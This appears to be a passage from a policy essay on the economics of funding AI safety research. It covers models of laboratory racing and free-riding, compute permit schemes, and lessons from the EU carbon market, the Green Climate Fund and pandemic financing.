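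The split deserves some caution because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in the model would put half their compute into making AI more capable. The contest's share therefore includes anything the other forces don't explain, such as motives the model leaves out. The 18 months and the 75% are also judgements, taken from a published scenario.

In this model, more safety research lowers the risk from racing much less than the common rule on speed does. Requiring every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute would cut the risk from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule would cut it to 4.1%. The difference is partly due to the assumption that five times the safety compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

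Gan also finds that the race would slow to the common-rule pace if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, because no laboratory could then get ahead. Making capability research a public good would remove much of the incentive to do it, which is the goal here. In practice, laboratories publish late and withhold some findings.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a single regulated laboratory, which has nobody to free-ride on, and asks who should give up compute for safety. The compute should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute once the dangerous stage is over. Below that share, capability research should give up some as well. The question of who should give up compute would remain even if every laboratory did its fair share.

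Free-riding can even make companies more careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its own product to learn from rivals' experiments, so too few firms enter the market. When being first is valuable enough, firms instead release too early.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is more profitable for both firms than restraint. Above (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even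 if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both firms prefer restraint but can get stuck in a race because neither can end it alone.

That middle case is more like the weakest-link good than the ten-country model. A firm that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, whereas a country that trusts the other nine to pay still gains by not paying. But trust depends on what the firms can see, and restraint can break down in the middle range if they can hide their newest models for long enough.

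Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so their model can't show whether anyone would pay for it, but it does show what faster research could do. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant danger of 0.3, the cutoffs at g = 0.5 are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint becomes possible. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In this model, a fund that sped up safety research could make restraint profitable even for firms that contributed nothing to the fund.

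## The record of paying for climate and pandemic protection

Christoph's scheme combines two policies that governments have already tried separately. The European Union (EU) made companies pay for carbon emissions, and rich countries promised money for climate and pandemic work in poorer ones. The EU's carbon market has mostly worked, though it took more than a decade. The promises have raised billions of dollars, but less than the climate and pandemic funds requested, and some of the promised money never arrived.

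### The EU carbon market

Each year, a power station or steelworks in the market has to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, national governments decided how many permits their own industries would get and gave nearly all of them away. Every government wanted to be generous to its own companies, so together they issued more permits than the plants needed. The permit price fell in 2006, when the first emissions data showed the surplus, and was almost zero the next year. The price recovered, then fell again after the 2008 financial crisis, when factories produced less and needed fewer permits.

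Free-riding caused the first crash in permit prices, even though the scheme was meant to prevent it. The EU responded by replacing the national caps with a single one in 2013 and lowering it every year. Since 2019 it has also run a reserve that takes permits off the market when the surplus grows too large. The permit price passed €100 in 2023. In Christoph's design, safer developers need fewer permits, which could leave the market with a glut. A similar reserve would help with this weakness.

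Christoph puts the fall in emissions covered by the EU Emissions Trading System at roughly 47%. European Commission data for 2025, reported in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), show a slightly larger fall, to half the 2005 level, with emissions on track for a 62% cut by 2030.

The market didn't cause all of that fall. In its previous annual report, the Commission credited wind and solar power and a shift from coal to gas, according to The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands*. A carbon price encourages both, but so do subsidies and cheap gas. Recessions also cut emissions. In Germany, emissions from industrial plants in the market fell 5.5% in 2025, and the country's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of that to a weak economy.

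Studies that isolate the market's effect find much smaller reductions. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023), in *The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance*, compared plants in the market with similar plants outside it in four countries and found that the market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that it saved 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. Permits were cheap for most of those years, so the effect may well have grown since. These smaller numbers are still a better starting point for judging what a permit market can do than the 47%, which measures the total fall in emissions.

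The EU could also enforce its rules on both companies and governments. A plant that hands in too few permits pays a fine of €100 for each missing tonne and still owes the permits. Poland opposed the reserve but was outvoted, and it lost its challenge in the EU's Court of Justice in 2018. No court could hold the United States or China to a cap on compute in this way.

EU law also directs most of the auction money to national governments and a share to a fund for the EU's poorer members. Christoph wants something similar for countries without auditors, but Kenya, for example, would have no vote in Washington, whereas the EU's poorer members vote in the body that sets the rules.

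The market is under political pressure even though courts and votes support it. The Commission proposed changes to it in 2026, and according to Carbon Brief, the climate think tank E3G has warned that politicians may weaken it as a short-term economic fix.

### Promises to the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries. Contributors owe it nothing until they promise money, and it cannot take them to court if they fail to pay. Every few years, governments announce what they will give, sign agreements, and then pay in instalments.

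The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) lists $10.64 billion in promises as of 31 July 2026 for the current round, which runs to the end of 2027. Governments had signed for $10.01 billion of that and paid $5.52 billion. Sweden had paid everything it promised, Germany half, and Italy none of its €300 million. Much of the unpaid money will probably come, since contributors to the previous round have paid nearly all of the $9.87 billion they signed for.

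That payment record looks better than it is because the table omits cancelled promises. It lists the United States as having promised and paid $2 billion in the first round. But in early 2025 the US government cancelled its outstanding pledges, worth $4 billion according to e-mc2.gr's *Green Climate Fund head urges others to step up*. The United States therefore paid about a third of the $6 billion it had promised.

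Contributors can also cut pledges they have already signed. At the fund's board meeting in mid-2026, civil-society observers protested that one contributor, which they did not name, had made a "massive cut" to its signed pledge. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) calls this unprecedented.

A newer fund for countries already damaged by climate disasters has done worse. Climate Funds Update (2026), a tracking project, counts $817 million in pledges and $446 million paid in.

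The pattern of giving doesn't fit the simplest version of the free-rider theory. In the ten-country model, a small economy has the least reason to pay because it gets back very little of what it spends. Yet Sweden promised the Green Climate Fund $763 million for the current round, or about $72 per resident, compared with about $26 per resident from Germany and $10 from Japan. The United States is not contributing. Swedish voters may care about the climate or about people in poor countries, and their government may value its reputation. That some states pay even when it isn't in their narrow self-interest is encouraging for a voluntary AI safety fund, but the fund would depend on whichever states happened to be generous.

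Generous donors also object when other wealthy countries don't pay. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the Green Climate Fund's board agreed to start raising money for 2028–2031 only after heated exchanges over calls by developed countries to widen the group of contributors. France's board member complained that wealthy Gulf states had pledged nothing, according to GCF Watch's *DAILY UPDATES*, and Saudi Arabia's replied that Gulf countries were already top providers of development aid. Countries negotiating an AI fund would have the same argument over whether Saudi Arabia or China counts as a rich country.

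The fund also pays for things that aren't global public goods. By its own accounting, 59% of its financing goes to adaptation, such as helping farmers cope with drought, which mostly benefits local people. Auditors in Nairobi would be similar, and donors might pay for them as aid even if Denmark gained nothing.

### Pandemics

UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) explains that disease control is a weakest-link good because an outbreak that one country fails to contain can spread to all the others. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratories in poor ones.

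The World Health Organization (WHO) gets its money from assessed and voluntary contributions. Members owe assessed contributions under a formula based largely on national income. Governments and foundations can add voluntary contributions, often for purposes they choose. These made up more than 75% of the budget according to *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), and donors can withdraw them at any time. In 2022, members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps, and they approved the first increase in 2023.

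Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts global health funding, while the country's mandatory assessed contribution to the WHO rises slightly (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). This is one budget in one country, but it is what one would expect if finance ministers cut optional items first.

Assessed contributions also have a weakness, because members can leave. The United States left the WHO, and China is now the organization's largest assessed contributor. China's voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). A formula sets China's assessed contribution, and China has no obligation to replace what the United States used to give.

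Governments also set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It opened with $1.4 billion in pledges, while campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. The fund's head later told Devex that it had raised $2 billion in its first year and wanted $2 billion more. Three months into the campaign for the additional $2 billion, the fund announced that it had close to half.

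The campaign then seems to have stalled. In June 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026) put total pledges since its launch at nearly $3 billion. The first $2 billion and half of the next $2 billion already came to $3 billion, so the later part of the campaign added very little. Countries requested more than six times the grant money the fund had available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026).

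The fund has awarded $1.4 billion in grants. It says these grants unlocked another $4 billion from the recipient countries and $6.1 billion from other international partners, though those governments and partners would have spent some of that money anyway. Still, the $4 billion suggests that poorer countries will pay a large part of the cost of protection that benefits them directly.

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to strengthen cooperation. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it can't take effect until governments agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products that companies develop from them. They missed the original deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. After two more weeks of talks that November, they are aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate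 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The dispute is about what countries get in return for sharing pathogen samples and genetic data. African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that vaccine makers sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Pakistan's delegate said that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). These governments have samples and data that others need, and they don't want to hand them over on trust. Countries with leading AI laboratories might bargain in the same way over access for foreign inspectors.

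### Ways to fund an AI body

Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what one for AI might cost. The cost depends mostly on what the organisation does. Summarising the science would take $5–50 million a year, enforcing standards $50–500 million, and running joint research $1–10 billion. The $200 million from the illustrative permit auction would pay for enforcing standards but not for joint research on that scale.

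Christoph's three sources of money are assessed contributions, voluntary contributions and the organisation's own earnings. Assessed contributions are the most reliable and give the organisation the most independence, but governments dislike recurring bills they can't control. He suggests charging members roughly in line with what they gain. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges by the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet. An AI organisation could charge by installed compute, but the United States, which has just left the WHO, would then owe the most.

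Voluntary money is easier to get, but a government that dislikes a decision can stop paying. Curl mentions observers who thought the WHO declared the coronavirus emergency late for fear of losing Chinese contributions. Almost any serious decision about AI would upset either the United States or China, so he wants the organisation to be able to do its core work even if all voluntary money stopped. He would accept such money for one-off reports and similar extras. He also recommends rules for donations that come with conditions, including a minimum number of donors per project and a cap on any one donor's share.

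An organisation that earns its own money depends less on governments, but its earnings rarely cover its costs. In Curl's example, some 45 companies would each pay about $200,000 for a compulsory audit, bringing in around $10 million a year. Christoph's auction could raise far more, but an organisation that depends on permit sales has a reason to sell more permits than is safe. A government can reduce this danger by having one body set the cap and another spend the money.

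Penalties matter as much as the formula. The United Nations suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023 because Lebanon hadn't paid its dues. CERN, the European physics laboratory, paused Greece's fees during its debt crisis so that Greece could stay a member. Curl wants both options for an AI body, which could withhold model evaluations or compute from members that simply refuse to pay. Withholding them works only on a country that needs those services, so it wouldn't work on one with better laboratories of its own.

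The World Bank has started offering governments financial incentives for projects that also benefit other countries. In *Making global benefits pay*, a brief for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, Schwab (2026) argues that the bank should give grants only when a project's domestic benefits are too small to persuade the country to act, and should otherwise lend.

Suppose an AI testing centre costs Kenya $10 million. If it is worth $12 million to Kenyans, a loan is enough, since Kenya comes out ahead after repaying it. If it is worth only $6 million to Kenyans but $20 million to everyone else, Kenya needs a grant of at least $4 million. The same rule would let Christoph's auction revenue fund more projects. It is hard to apply because Kenya knows more than the bank does about what the centre is worth to Kenyans and gains by understating it. Schwab accepts that the assessment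 is complex but expects it to improve with experience.

### AI beside carbon and pandemics

| | Carbon in the EU | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Thousands of plants under one legal order | Nearly every country | About 40 companies, fewer at the frontier |
| What a regulator can measure | Tonnes emitted | No single unit | Compute |
| Visibility of the harm | Gradual | Sudden and recent | Catastrophe still a forecast |
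| Gain from defecting | The cost of the permits | Avoiding lost trade and tourism after an outbreak | A lead over rivals |
| Time | Over a decade to get a lasting high price | Five years of talks, unfinished | Two to three years, in Christoph's estimate |

The small number of AI companies helps Christoph's case, because inspecting 40 developers is much easier than inspecting thousands of chimneys. But it also gives a few governments a veto. When the United States stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, the other contributors still promised more than $10 billion, whereas a compute cap would cover little without the United States. Curl makes a related point about the chip supply chain, which is concentrated in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. These countries can already write export controls with a few allies, so they have little reason to hand control to an international body.

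The analogy is strongest on measurement. The EU could create a carbon market because it could count emissions in tonnes. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for pandemic preparedness, which may be one reason it still depends on pledges. Compute can also be counted, but developers learn to get more out of the same amount every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much damage now as it did in 2005. A fixed cap on compute would therefore allow increasingly capable models, and the regulator would have to keep lowering it to hold capabilities at the same level.

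The case for funding AI safety is weaker on visible harm, though this may matter less than it seems. The Pandemic Fund raised most of its money soon after COVID-19 and struggled once the memory faded. Europe, however, started its carbon market before most Europeans had felt much harm from climate change, because governments trusted the scientific consensus. Experts disagree much more about the risks from AI, so a body that summarises the evidence, the cheapest item on Curl's list, might have to come first.

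The analogy with AI is weakest on the gain from defecting. A power company that cheats on emissions permits saves the price of some permits but doesn't take over the electricity market. An AI developer that trains a bigger model than its rivals might win most of the industry, and its government might also expect a military advantage. A fine large enough to deter the power company may therefore be a minor expense for the developer.

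Christoph's own timeline also counts against his proposal. In February 2026, he wrote that governments had two to three years before the concentration of AI in a few firms would make reform much harder. He also notes that carbon markets took years to calibrate. Governments could avoid some of that delay by copying what the EU learned and using auctions and a reserve from the start. But an international compute market would start without the parliament, court and majority voting that the EU already had, which let it overrule members such as Poland. Even with these, the EU took a little over three years to go from a formal proposal in 2001 to a working market in 2005.
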